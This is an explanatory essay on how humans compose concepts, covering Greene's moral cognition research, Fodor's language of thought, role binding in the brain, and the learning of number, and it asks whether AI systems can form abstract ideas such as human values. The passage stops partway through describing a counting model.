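# Whether mathematics, religion and ethics depend on combining concepts, and whether AI systems can combine them

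## What it means to combine concepts, and why it matters for AI

In the study of mind and language, composition means building a complex thought or sentence from simpler parts, where the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and how they are arranged. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words. A reader who had in mind only the ideas of a dog, a cat and chasing could not tell which animal was running away, so a thought is more than a set of active concepts. In *Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene*, a 2019 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, the Harvard psychologist uses this pair of sentences to explain what his laboratory studies.

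Moral thinking also depends on how concepts are combined. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, discusses the dilemma in which a bystander could save five people from an oncoming trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge. A brain that only activated the concepts of a trolley, a footbridge, five and a man would hold what Greene calls a "semantic stew". To judge the case, a person has to represent the five people as being on the tracks and the man as being on the footbridge.

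Numbers, gods and duties raise a further difficulty because nobody can see or touch them. On one account, people form these concepts by combining simpler ones and by using general skills that they apply to every other subject. If that is right, an AI system that combines concepts poorly might lack the ones it needs to represent what people value.

### The basic terms

A concept is a mental or machine representation that groups things together and can be used in many different thoughts. The thought that birds fly uses the concept of a bird, and so does the thought that birds have feathers. Reuse is the harder requirement to meet. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of grouping without a concept. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds r and l, so their hearing sorts sounds into groups, but a speaker can do this without being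 able to think anything about the sound r.

Some philosophers would object to calling concepts representations. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe two alternatives. On one view, a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. On the other, it is an abstract object, a meaning that different thinkers can grasp. The choice affects how we judge whether an AI system has a concept. If a concept is an ability, a machine that sorts and infers correctly has it. If a concept is a representation, correct behaviour is only evidence that the machine has it, and it makes sense to look inside the machine as well. Cognitive scientists mostly treat concepts as representations.

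An abstract concept is one whose instances share no perceptible feature. Dogs look and sound somewhat alike, but three apples, three days and three broken promises share only their number. Abstract concepts can still combine with others. *Concepts as plug-and-play devices* (Shea, 2022) lists both DOG and NUMBER among the recombinable components of thought, and "three dogs" combines an abstract concept with a concrete one.

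When words combine, their meaning can depend on how they are grouped as well as on their order. "Big dogs and cats", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), has two meanings with the same word order, depending on whether "big" describes only the dogs or both animals. Idioms are a likely exception to composition, since nobody could work out the meaning of "pull strings" from the meanings of "pull" and "strings". But they are not a clear-cut one. People also say "pull legal strings", as the entry on compositionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and "legal" keeps its usual meaning inside the idiom.

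Combining concepts can produce new concepts as well as whole thoughts. The standard example is BACHELOR, which combines UNMARRIED and MAN according to the classical theory of concepts. On that theory, GOODNESS and JUSTICE would also break down into lists of conditions. But everyday categories fit the theory badly. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people sort atypical members of a category more slowly and less accurately than typical ones, a difference that the classical theory gives no reason to expect. People may still build some concepts out of others, but they cannot always do so by listing conditions.

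Systematicity means that anyone who can think one combination of concepts can also think its rearrangements. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but may be unable to think that whales are mammals, which takes different concepts. Productivity is the ability to form an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of parts. One can think of John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on. Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Concepts and Compositionality*, give the example of an opera on Maui whose cast includes Genghis Khan, Aretha Franklin and a basketball team, which readers can understand even though they have never come across it before. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, recount that theorists have long given composition a central place in explaining human intelligence, largely because of this open-endedness.

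Systematicity is harder to dismiss than productivity, because it concerns thoughts that people do have. A sceptic can dismiss productivity as an idealisation, since nobody thinks infinitely many thoughts. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents both properties as arguments for the hypothesis that thinking uses an inner code with word-like parts and rules for combining them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived this medieval idea in 1975.

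Categorisation is treating different things as instances of one kind, such as counting both a sparrow and a penguin as birds. It need not depend on appearance. For example, children reliably insist that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat.

Induction is inferring a general rule from a limited number of cases, and the cases alone never determine the rule. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) imagine a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. A learner might guess "3,4 -> 5" by reasoning along the number line, or "3,4 -> 3" by assuming that valid strings reuse the characters of the example. Both guesses fit the evidence. A learner's inductive bias leads it to favour one over the other, and a machine's bias may differ from a person's.

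### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, loose imitations of neurons, with links between them. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function f. Its output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

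where the x's are the incoming signals, the w's are the weights and b is a constant that the network also learns. The weights start out random and the output starts out useless. Training means giving the network examples, measuring its error, and nudging every weight in whichever direction makes the error smaller. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error through the links, finds that direction for each weight.

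A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Suppose the text runs "the dog chased the" and the next word is "cat". If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.2, its error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6. A probability of 0.5 would reduce the error to about 0.7, so training adjusts the weights to make "cat" more likely in that position. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a human learner needs 10 million to 100 million words.

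Most such models are transformers, in which the information at one position in the text can affect which other positions the model draws on. When processing "chased", the model can draw on "dog" even if many words separate them. Developers usually train the models further, for example to follow instructions and to reason step by step in writing.

Nobody puts concepts into the network by hand during this process. A model has the concept of a dog if some pattern of activity across its units recurs when dogs are the topic, and later stages of the computation use that pattern. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay introduction to research on the insides of networks, gives a reason to doubt that networks use the simplest arrangement, one unit for each concept. Under that arrangement, a network with 1,000 units could hold at most 1,000 concepts. Researchers have also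 found a unit in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If concepts are patterns over many units, a network has room for far more of them, much as a few letters can make many words.

Researchers at Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, look for interpretable building blocks in a network, which they call "features", and trace how these interact to produce an output. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that re-expresses a network's activity as a small number of active features. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual units in one type of layer describe a language model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do.

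If concepts are patterns, we can write each one as a list of numbers, one for each unit: d for the dog, c for the cat, h for chasing. Suppose a network represented a sentence by adding up the patterns of its words. "The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" would both come out as d + h + c, which is Greene's stew, because the order of addition makes no difference. To keep the sentences apart, the network has to mark who does what, perhaps with one pattern for a dog that chases and another for a dog that flees. But if it had to learn a separate pattern for every noun in every role, it would fail on new sentences. Composition needs a general way of attaching any concept to any role.

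### The argument about human values

We can state the worry about AI as an argument in which steps 3 and 5 are conclusions drawn from the earlier steps.

1. People build abstract ideas by composing simpler concepts and by general reasoning, such as categorisation and induction.
2. Current AI systems may compose concepts poorly.
3. So these systems may not form abstract ideas of this kind.
4. Human values are abstract ideas of this kind.
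5. So these systems may fail to represent human values.

Greene supplies part of the motivation, with his argument that nobody can put morality into a flexible machine without first learning more about how brains compose structured thoughts. Every step has opponents:

- Marc Hauser and John Mikhail dispute premise 1 for morality, since they think the mind has machinery specifically for moral judgement.
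- Griffiths and colleagues dispute premise 2, while Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, defend the challenge to neural networks that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn issued in 1988.
- Step 3 faces contrary evidence in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), whose four experiments found language models learning logical concepts and composing thoughts with them.
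- Premise 4 sits badly with the work of psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt, who give quick emotional intuition the larger part in moral judgement.
- Believers in natural abstractions, summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at because they help with prediction, doubt step 5.

Evidence for premise 2 goes out of date quickly. In the 2019 interview, Greene doubted that the algorithms of the time could describe a picture of a goat, a dog and Winston Churchill on roller skates in a rowboat on a purple ocean. By 2025, Griffiths and colleagues could point to an image generator that draws a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square on request. They also note that such systems sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or fail on statistically rare combinations. Anyone who holds premise 2 now has to rely on failures like these, because it is no longer plausible that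 AI systems are generally unable to combine concepts.

The argument also has a gap. Premise 1 describes how people arrive at abstract ideas, so step 3 follows only if machines have no other way to reach them. One obvious possibility is that a language model gets such ideas from text written by people who already had them.

### Using, forming and caring

"The system has the concept of duty" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

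Saying that an AI system has a concept can mean that it uses a ready-made one. Human writing often uses the word "duty" alongside people's judgements about duties. A model that sorts new cases as people would, and draws the conclusions they would draw, is using the concept. The model might not have been able to arrive at the idea unaided, but most people who understand prime numbers didn't arrive at that idea unaided either. A model that misjudges a case of duty may still have the concept and apply it badly, just as someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles may have a concept that refers to arthritis and be wrong about the disease.

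Forming a new concept is harder than combining existing ones. In 1944 the lawyer Raphael Lemkin introduced the word "genocide" for a crime that had no name of its own, joining a Greek word for a people to a Latin root for killing. Whether learning can do more than recombine existing concepts is an old puzzle. If it cannot, a learner can never think anything that those concepts could not already express. Fodor concluded that people do not learn their basic concepts, though experience may trigger them. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey disagrees. She argues that children extend the range of what they can think when they learn the concept of natural number.

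This leaves a second gap in the argument, between steps 3 and 5. A system that could not form new abstract ideas might still represent the values that people have already named and written about at length. Its weakness would appear when it needed a concept that nobody had named yet, as Lemkin did.

A person or system can have a concept without caring about what it names. Philosophers of mind sometimes picture the difference with two boxes. The mental sentence "there is orange juice in the refrigerator" is a belief when it is in the belief box, where it serves as a basis for inference, and a desire when it is in the desire box, where it helps move the person to act. The sentence contains the same concepts in both boxes. A con artist has to understand trust very well but need not value it. Similarly, a language model could accurately represent what its users value, and use that representation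 to predict what they will write, without being motivated to bring about what they value. Step 5 is only about representation. A system without any concept of human values could not deliberately pursue them, but showing that a system has the concept does not establish what motivates it.

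## The case that abstract ideas are built from simpler ones

Greene argues that, as far as anyone can tell, human brains have no separate part for moral judgement, unlike Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who has an add-on "ethical subroutine". When people in a brain scanner judge moral cases, researchers see activity that tracks how much each option is worth, which explicit rule applies and what the people in the case intended. The same circuits do the same work when someone weighs a risk against a reward, overrides a habit to follow an instruction, or keeps track of who believes what. Greene compares morality with the category of vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically closer to a lawn mower than to a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they do. On this view, moral thinking is ordinary thinking whose function is to let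 otherwise selfish individuals gain from living together.

A brain scanner averages the activity of many neurons, so it could miss a small circuit that handles only moral questions. Greene answers that behavioural studies also suggest people use the same mental resources for moral and non-moral choices. Hauser and Mikhail still disagree. But if Greene is right, a full explanation of moral thinking must include the general mental machinery it uses, which psychologists know rather little about. They can explain some responses to the footbridge dilemma by competition between brain regions linked to emotion and regions linked to deliberate control, but nothing in their data relates specifically to a trolley, a footbridge or five lives.

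Yet people who hear the dilemma assign each concept its role, and they also fill in unstated facts, such as that the man would fall quickly. If the five people stood on the footbridge and the one man on the tracks, the same concepts would form a quite different moral problem. So a machine that judged unfamiliar moral cases as flexibly as people do would also need to be able to put any concept in any role.

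Greene considers the objection that if morality requires a theory of thinking, then thinking should require a theory of neurons, neurons a theory of particles, and so on. Greene replies that how deep a theory must go depends on its purpose. A sailor can manage without atmospheric physics, but a climate modeler can't, and building a moral machine is more like building a climate model. Greene admits not knowing whether the research will ever help moral psychology.

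In the 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Greene also says that nobody meets a person who understands democratic politics before understanding objects. This order fits the idea that people build abstract understanding on simpler understanding. It is weak evidence, though, because children also hear about objects much earlier and more often than about elections.

Greene had doubts about the neural networks of 2019 and proposed a test for them. Researchers would teach a network about giraffes chasing lions and lions chasing giraffes, show it what a Komodo dragon looks like, and see whether it could understand a giraffe chasing a Komodo dragon. By 2024, according to Russin and colleagues, language models could produce complex grammatical sentences, cogent chains of reasoning and original computer programs, all of which researchers had thought required composition. Greene's argument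 about people doesn't depend on how well networks perform.

### Fodor's two arguments

Greene calls the missing theory the language of thought, which is Fodor's name for it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Fodor modelled the case for it on the linguist Noam Chomsky's arguments about grammar.

The argument from productivity starts from people's ability to have new thoughts. Few people have wondered how many kilograms of citrus fruit Antarctic research stations receive in a year, but anyone can understand the question at once. To keep producing new thoughts from a limited stock of concepts, the mind needs rules it can reapply to their results, as when someone thinks that Jo went to the shop, then to the park, then to the shop again. Such rules need separable parts to work on, so Fodor concluded that thoughts have parts, much as sentences have words.

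Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument from systematicity starts from the fact that anyone who can think "Louise called Abdel" can also think "Abdel called Louise". A mind that stored every thought whole might have one without the other. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, we should expect anyone who can think one to be able to think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument to creatures without language, reasoning that an animal that can learn that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can presumably learn the reverse. Baboons may be an example, since they keep track of who dominates whom and can add new members to the hierarchy, though researchers dispute how to interpret this.

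*Explainability Through Systematicity*, a 2025 paper on AI, questions the inference from systematicity to an inner language. The paper points out that "the systematicity of thought" can refer either to patterns in what thinkers can think or to structure in what they think about. The facts that Louise called Abdel and that Abdel called Louise are related regardless of how anyone thinks about them. A mind could keep track of such relations using a code without word-like parts, as long as it learned to respect them. Fodor inferred an inner language as the best explanation of systematicity, so his conclusion gets weaker as rival explanations improve.

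The two arguments are also limited in what they could prove about abstract ideas, because they concern whole thoughts. They give a reason to think that the thought "lying is unjust" has parts, but no reason to think that the concept UNJUST does. In a language of thought, an abstract concept can be a single basic symbol, just as "justice" is a single word. This is an advantage over theories on which people think in images, since nobody can draw a picture of justice in general. But it doesn't explain where the symbol came from, so someone who believes that people construct their abstract concepts needs a further account of how they do it.

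### The case since 2022

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, which first appeared online in 2022, largely set Fodor's two arguments aside. Maps also have parts that combine, so composition alone doesn't show that a representation is like a language. They look instead for six properties:

- Discrete parts. One can delete "pink" from "pink square" and keep "square", but nobody can remove the pink from a picture of a pink square and leave the rest alone.
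- Independence of roles and fillers. John is the same John in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of the lover is the same in both.
- Predicates that apply to subjects, so that the result is true or false, as in "John smokes".
- Logical operators, such as NOT, AND, OR and IF.
- Automatic inference that follows the form of a thought, for instance from "A or B" and "not A" to "B".
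- Abstract content, such as a symbol for bottles that leaves out any particular shape or colour.

They predict that these properties tend to occur together, even in parts of the mind that seem least like language. In one of their examples, from visual memory, people who have seen several coloured objects sometimes remember the colour of one as belonging to another. That mistake makes sense if the mind stores colours separately from objects and then attaches one to the wrong object, but it would be odd if the mind stored something like a photograph.

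The journal printed the article with some thirty commentaries. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argued that human thinking fits the predictions poorly for the first, second and fourth properties in the list. For instance, it would count against the hypothesis if people's concept GREEN changed whenever they applied it to an apple instead of a pen. Hartshorne and co-authors accepted language-like representations as part of the best account, but thought that nobody can understand them in isolation from the rest of it. Another commentator doubted that anyone could falsify the hypothesis.

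That last complaint has some force. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't treat the six properties as individually necessary, and they allow for several languages of thought in one mind, alongside images, maps and network-like processes. So failing to find one property in one place is only weak evidence against their view. The prediction that the properties cluster is testable, but only as a matter of degree. In February 2026, *The Cross‐Linguistic Coordination of Overt Attention and Speech Production* still listed as open questions whether the representations are symbolic at all and whether the rules for combining them are logical or probabilistic.

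### Making a new concept and choosing it

Computational models in this tradition offer the missing account of how a person could construct a concept. The modeller gives an artificial learner a few basic symbols and rules for combining them. The learner treats each combination as a hypothesis about what a new word means, and ranks the hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × P(d | h)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(h), is how plausible the hypothesis was before seeing the data, and the likelihood, P(d | h), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Their product is proportional to the posterior, P(h | d), which is how plausible the hypothesis is after seeing the data. Shorter expressions get a higher prior. One simple way to do this is to halve the prior for each additional symbol.

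Suppose that a learner is looking at equal numbers of blue and green objects, and a speaker who makes a mistake one time in a hundred points out three "wudsies", all of them blue. BLUE has one symbol and BLUE OR GREEN has three, so BLUE starts with a lead of 4 to 1. Each example had a 0.99 probability of being blue if the word means BLUE, but only 0.5 if it means BLUE OR GREEN. Three blue examples multiply the odds by (0.99/0.5)³, or about 7.8, so BLUE now leads by about 31 to 1. If the speaker then points out a green wudsy, that multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and puts BLUE OR GREEN slightly ahead. After a second green one, it leads by about 80 to 1.

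The learner formed the winning candidate by composition, and might never have thought of it before. The learner also categorised each object as blue or green, without which the examples could not have favoured either candidate. The learner needed induction to choose between the candidates, because composition produces far more of them than anyone could use.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman taught people harder concepts of this kind. One concept was "wudsy", the tallest object that is either blue or green. This is already a little abstract, because whether an object is a wudsy depends on what else is in the group. The researchers then compared people's learning with that of different models. Models that used only basic features, or similarity to earlier examples, did badly. Models with a single logical operator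 did better, those with a full set (AND, OR, NOT, IF and IF AND ONLY IF) did better still, and those that also had quantifiers, such as ALL and SOME, did best. Other researchers have built models of this kind for kinship, number and moral rules.

The formula's odds depend on which symbols the learner starts with, because those symbols determine which expressions are short. A learner with a basic symbol for "blue or green" would have begun with different odds. Also, nobody thinks the brain writes out all the candidates and multiplies their probabilities. It may approximate the same result by quite different means, so a good fit between the model and people's answers is only indirect evidence of symbols in the head.

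### Who did what to whom

More direct evidence would come from finding the parts of a thought in the brain. Steven Frankland and Greene looked for them in 2015, in two experiments that Neuroscience News' *Building New Thoughts* summarises. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. In the first experiment, they found a region in the left temporal lobe whose activity differed between sentences with the same words in different roles, such as "the baby kicked the grandfather" and "the grandfather kicked the baby". Its activity also predicted a response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that depended on who kicked whom.

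The second experiment tested whether the brain represents the agent (the one who acts) separately from the patient (the one acted upon). Twenty-five people read 60 different statements, six times each, made from four nouns (man, girl, dog and cat) and five verbs such as "chased" and "scratched". Half the sentences were passive, so word order alone did not show who acted. An algorithm learned patterns of brain activity from sentences with four of the verbs and was then tested on sentences with the fifth. It identified agents better than chance from activity in one small area, and patients from activity in the area next to it. Because it succeeded with verbs it had not trained on, the brain seemed to reuse the same pattern for a dog that acts with different verbs.

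Frankland and Greene compared the two areas to data registers, the slots in which a computer temporarily stores the current value of a variable. In the interview, Greene illustrates the advantage of variables with the conversion of Celsius to Fahrenheit. A computer could store a huge table of every temperature in both scales, but a formula with a variable works for any temperature. A brain with a slot for "who did it" could likewise represent any agent.

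The effects were tiny. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the original results were no more than one percentage point above that, according to Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*. They reanalysed the data from the second experiment to see whether the slots are really separate. They assumed that the brain's pattern for a sentence is a sum:

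pattern("the cat chased the dog") = cat-as-agent + dog-as-patient

(they left out the verb). Since each animal's pattern depends on its role, the reversed sentence gives a different sum. If an area held information only about agents, adding the patient to a model should not improve its predictions of the area's activity. Lalisse and Smolensky found that including both roles did improve them. In the supposed agent area, accuracy for patients rose from 25.6% to 26.3%, and in the patient area it rose from 26.5% to 27.3%. They concluded that both areas carry information about both roles, in overlapping patterns quite unlike a computer's registers.

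This reanalysis was exploratory, did not correct for the number of tests, and left it unclear how much, if at all, the patterns depend on role. If it is right, the brain still attaches concepts to roles, but in a way that Smolensky proposed for artificial neural networks in 1990. In that case, evidence that people compose thoughts would not suggest that artificial networks can't.

Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, used a larger and less repetitive set of sentences. They analysed data from 48 people, who each read 240 statements once, such as one about a moose surprising a hawk. A Google search found no active version of any statement, so the combinations were probably new to the readers. For each person, they fitted a model to 200 of the statements and tested how well it predicted brain activity for the other 40. The temporal region again used broad roles, such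 as the moose as the one who acts, whatever the verb. A region at the front of the brain used narrow roles, such as the moose as the one who surprises. People therefore seem to use both kinds. Frankland and Greene note that networks trained by backpropagation typically learn the narrow kind, while conventional computer programs tend to use the broad kind.

All this evidence is about animals and people who chase, bump or surprise one another. It supports the idea that the brain reuses concepts in different roles, but it doesn't yet show how anyone forms a concept such as duty.

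### Squares, baboons and mental programs

Experiments on geometry come closer to abstract ideas. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Joël Fagot, Serge Caparos and colleagues (2021) showed people six four-sided figures of varying size and orientation. Five had the same shape, and the sixth had one corner moved, always by the same distance. The shared shape ranged from a square to a figure with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles. People found the odd figure much more easily when the shared shape was regular.

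The effect appeared in French adults and kindergarten children. It also appeared in Himba adults in Namibia who had no schooling and no words for the shapes, so schooling and vocabulary can't easily explain it. Baboons learned to pick the odd one out among other pictures, but they did no better when the shapes were regular, even after long training. An image-recognition network predicted the baboons' errors well, but predicting the humans' errors required a model that described each shape by a list of properties, such as parallel sides and right angles.

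Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2022) draw on results like these in *Symbols and mental programs* to propose that humans have several languages of thought, for shapes, music, mathematics and other domains. Each has a small set of symbols, which people combine into something like a computer program. A program for a square can be short: draw a line, turn 90 degrees, and repeat until there are four sides. An irregular figure needs a separate instruction for each side and corner. The length of the shortest program should then predict how hard a shape is to remember. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report a test of this in which people studied shapes for as long as they liked and picked them out again after a short delay. People took longer at both steps for shapes with longer programs. In a similar study, people watched a sequence of dots and guessed where the next one would appear, and the complexity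 of the sequence in such a language predicted their errors.

Two later findings count against the stronger conclusions. *Human-like geometric abstraction in large pre-trained neural networks* (Declan Campbell, Sreejan Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that bigger networks with more training data behave much more like people on tasks of this kind. The 2021 comparison therefore applies to the networks it used, not to neural networks in general. *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder, 2025) reported that carrion crows, too, find intruders more easily among regular shapes, so a preference for regularity may not require a human brain or a program made of symbols. The evidence from description length supports Dehaene's proposal better, because description length predicts which shapes and sequences people will find hard.

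### Whether language does the combining

Dehaene and colleagues place their languages of thought outside the brain's usual language areas. By contrast, the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2003) that infants and animals share several separate systems of knowledge, including ones about objects, places and numbers, and that people combine them by learning a natural language such as English. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* calls this kind of view the cognitive conception of language. Its rival is the communicative conception, which holds that language only carries thoughts from one mind to another.

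Spelke's best-known evidence comes from experiments with disoriented people in a rectangular room. If a toy is in a corner with a long wall to its left, the shape of the room narrows the search to two opposite corners, and a blue wall would show which of the two is right. Toddlers watched someone hide the toy, and the experimenters then turned them around until they were disoriented. The toddlers searched both corners equally and ignored the blue wall. Adults combined the two clues, even while clapping out a rhythm, but they searched like toddlers when they had to repeat a stream of speech during the task. The speech task seemed to occupy whatever mental process combines "left" with "blue". Later work weakened this conclusion. Fish and monkeys combined shape and colour in similar rooms, and Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe (2008) found that adults could do so while repeating speech if they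 had clearer instructions.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people can think without language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what other people believe. In healthy people, the brain areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all during such tasks. This is strong evidence that adults can combine concepts without using language at that moment. It is weaker evidence that people can learn concepts without language, because people with aphasia usually acquired theirs before they lost language, which may have helped them learn.

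Experiments with pictures and films fit the view of Fedorenko and colleagues. *Thematic roles* describes a study in which adults saw a scene, such as a girl pushing a boy, for as little as 37 milliseconds and could tell better than chance who was acting on whom. Wang, Cherkassky and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying thematic roles from neural representations*, showed people short videos of animals and trained an algorithm to tell from brain activity whether a rabbit was punching or being punched. The algorithm also worked on people whose data it had not trained on, with an average accuracy of 0.66. The adults in both studies had a language, so neither study rules out that language shaped the roles. *Generative Grammar* goes further, arguing that humans probably share much of their structured thought with other species and are unusual mainly in being able to communicate it.

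The dispute matters for AI systems that learn mostly from text. If people use English to combine concepts, a model that masters English has also learned how to combine them. If people combine concepts before they speak, text records only the results, and a model would have to infer how the parts fit together, which it might still be able to do.

### Mithen's prehistory

In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), the archaeologist Steven Mithen proposes that earlier humans had distinct intelligences for dealing with other people, with plants and animals, and with tools, and could not easily combine them. In his account, people became able to do so between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, which made art, religion and science possible. For example, a carved ivory figure with a lion's head on a human body was found in a cave in southern Germany. Its maker combined knowledge of people and of animals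 with a toolmaker's skill. Gods are a similar mixture, since they have thoughts and wishes like a person's but lack an ordinary body.

The lion figure is good evidence that somebody combined two concepts about 40,000 years ago. The rest of the theory has less support. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that pigments, long-distance exchange and sophisticated tools appeared gradually in Africa, many of them long before Mithen's date. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving patterns on ochre more than 70,000 years ago. An absence of carvings doesn't show that people couldn't imagine them. They may have carved in wood, which rots, or lived in groups too small to keep a craft going.

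The claim is easier to defend without the dates. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes a concept as giving access to information that different systems in the mind store separately. For example, readers who imagine a crab skiing in a graduation gown can work out what it does with its claws, because they can draw on the images and beliefs linked to both CRAB and SKIING. Shea says this kind of thinking contributed to legal systems, organised religion and science, but also lists cultural inheritance, good eyesight, skilled hands and language as likely causes.

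## How the concept of number might be built

Number is a good test of the idea that people build abstract concepts. Psychologists have studied what infants can do before they learn number words and how children's understanding changes over the next few years. If the idea is right, a child should be able to reach a concept such as "exactly seven" by combining abilities it already has.

### What infants start with

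Human infants and other animals share two abilities that deal with quantity. One keeps track of individual objects. If infants watch someone hide one, two or three objects in a box, they search until they have found them all, but their performance drops sharply with more than three. *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019) explains this by supposing that the mind holds a separate symbol for each object and has room for only about three at a time.

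The other ability is estimating larger quantities. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, and they notice such differences between sequences of sounds. Success depends on the ratio between the quantities, so 8 and 9 are much harder to tell apart than 8 and 16. But Feigenson, Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke (2004) report in a review that infants fail to tell 1 dot from 2, or 2 from 4, in experiments that control for cues such as total area. These pairs have the same ratio as 8 and 16, so the failure suggests that infants handle small sets differently.

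Neither object tracking nor estimation gives a child the number seven. Object tracking is limited to three or four objects, and even then it supplies a symbol for each object but none for their number. Estimation can reach seven, but the estimate overlaps with those for six and eight. Carey and Barner argue that sharper estimates wouldn't help, because an estimate is a magnitude, like a length. Every whole number has a next one, but there is no next length after seven centimetres. An overall magnitude also carries no information about whether the items in two sets pair off one to one, which is what makes the sets exactly equal in number.

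### Learning the number words

Soon after their second birthday, many American children can recite the number words up to about ten. To find out what the words mean to them, researchers put out a pile of toys, such as ten plastic fish, and ask for different numbers of them. A "two-knower" reliably hands over two fish when asked for two, and doesn't hand over two for every other number as well. Children pass through these stages in this "give me N" task and related ones:

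- Shortly after age 2, they can recite the list but don't know what the words mean.
- Over roughly the next year, they learn "one", then some months later "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". Asked for more, they grab a handful.
- Between about 3½ and 4, they become able to count out any number on their list.
- At about 5½, they show that they understand that every number has a next one, without end.

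The third stage is surprising because children don't go on to learn "five", "six" and "seven" one at a time, as we would expect if they only associated words with quantities.

Children who have just reached this stage still understand less than their counting suggests. About half of them can't work out that adding one object to a set of four makes five. In another experiment, children shared 15 sweets equally among three recipients, counted one share, and then had to say how many the others had. Most five-year-olds could answer, but four-year-olds, who were old enough to count correctly, could not. Some children may therefore first learn counting as a procedure and later work out why it gives the right answer.

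Estimation seems to contribute little to the early meanings of number words. Carey and colleagues took 60 children who had recently learned to count and trained them to pick out the picture with ten animals, for example when the other picture had 20. The children learned the training pictures but did no better than chance with new animals in new arrangements, even though children of that age can easily see the difference between 10 and 20. They had apparently not linked "ten" to a rough amount.

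### Carey's account

Susan Carey proposes that children use the memorised list of number words as a framework and learn what the words mean afterwards. At first the words have only an order, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, calls such a list a placeholder structure.

The child separately learns what the first few number words mean, with help from object tracking. A child might store a pair of fingers in long-term memory as the model for "two" and apply the word to any set that matches those fingers one to one. Grammar can also help. Some dialects of Slovenian have a special form for exactly two things, and children who hear it learn "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialects lack it.

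A three-knower can then notice that moving one word along the list goes with having one more object. Carey (2004) describes this as a "wild analogy" between the order of the words and the order of the sets. The child generalises that, for any word on the list, if it refers to sets of n things, the next word refers to sets of n + 1 things. "Seven" now means one more than six, which the child could not have learned from the list or from object tracking alone. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

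The ages above don't fit a single leap very well, since children take another year or two to learn that every number has a successor. So Carey and Barner describe a slower process, in which children learn the logic of counting by counting over and over. They leave open whether starting to count correctly involves any insight.

The history of counting partly parallels how children learn numbers. Many languages have had words for numbers up to three or four but no counting system. People went beyond these numbers with tallies, often by matching objects to fingers, toes and other body parts in a fixed order, so that any two counts ending at the elbow came from sets of the same size. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five translates as "one-hand". But the inventors of tallies knew that they were matching things one to one, while a modern child is given a list of number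 words without an explanation.

### A model that learns to count

Critics complained that bootstrapping was too vague. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answered by writing a computer model of it. Their artificial learner hears number words paired with sets of objects and looks for a rule that takes any set and gives the right word. It builds candidate rules from these basic operations:

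- testing whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
- picking out a member of a set, removing members, and finding the union or overlap of two sets
- AND, OR, NOT and IF
- moving forwards or backwards in the memorised list of words, and checking whether two words are the same
- recursion, which means that a rule can use itself as one of its own steps.

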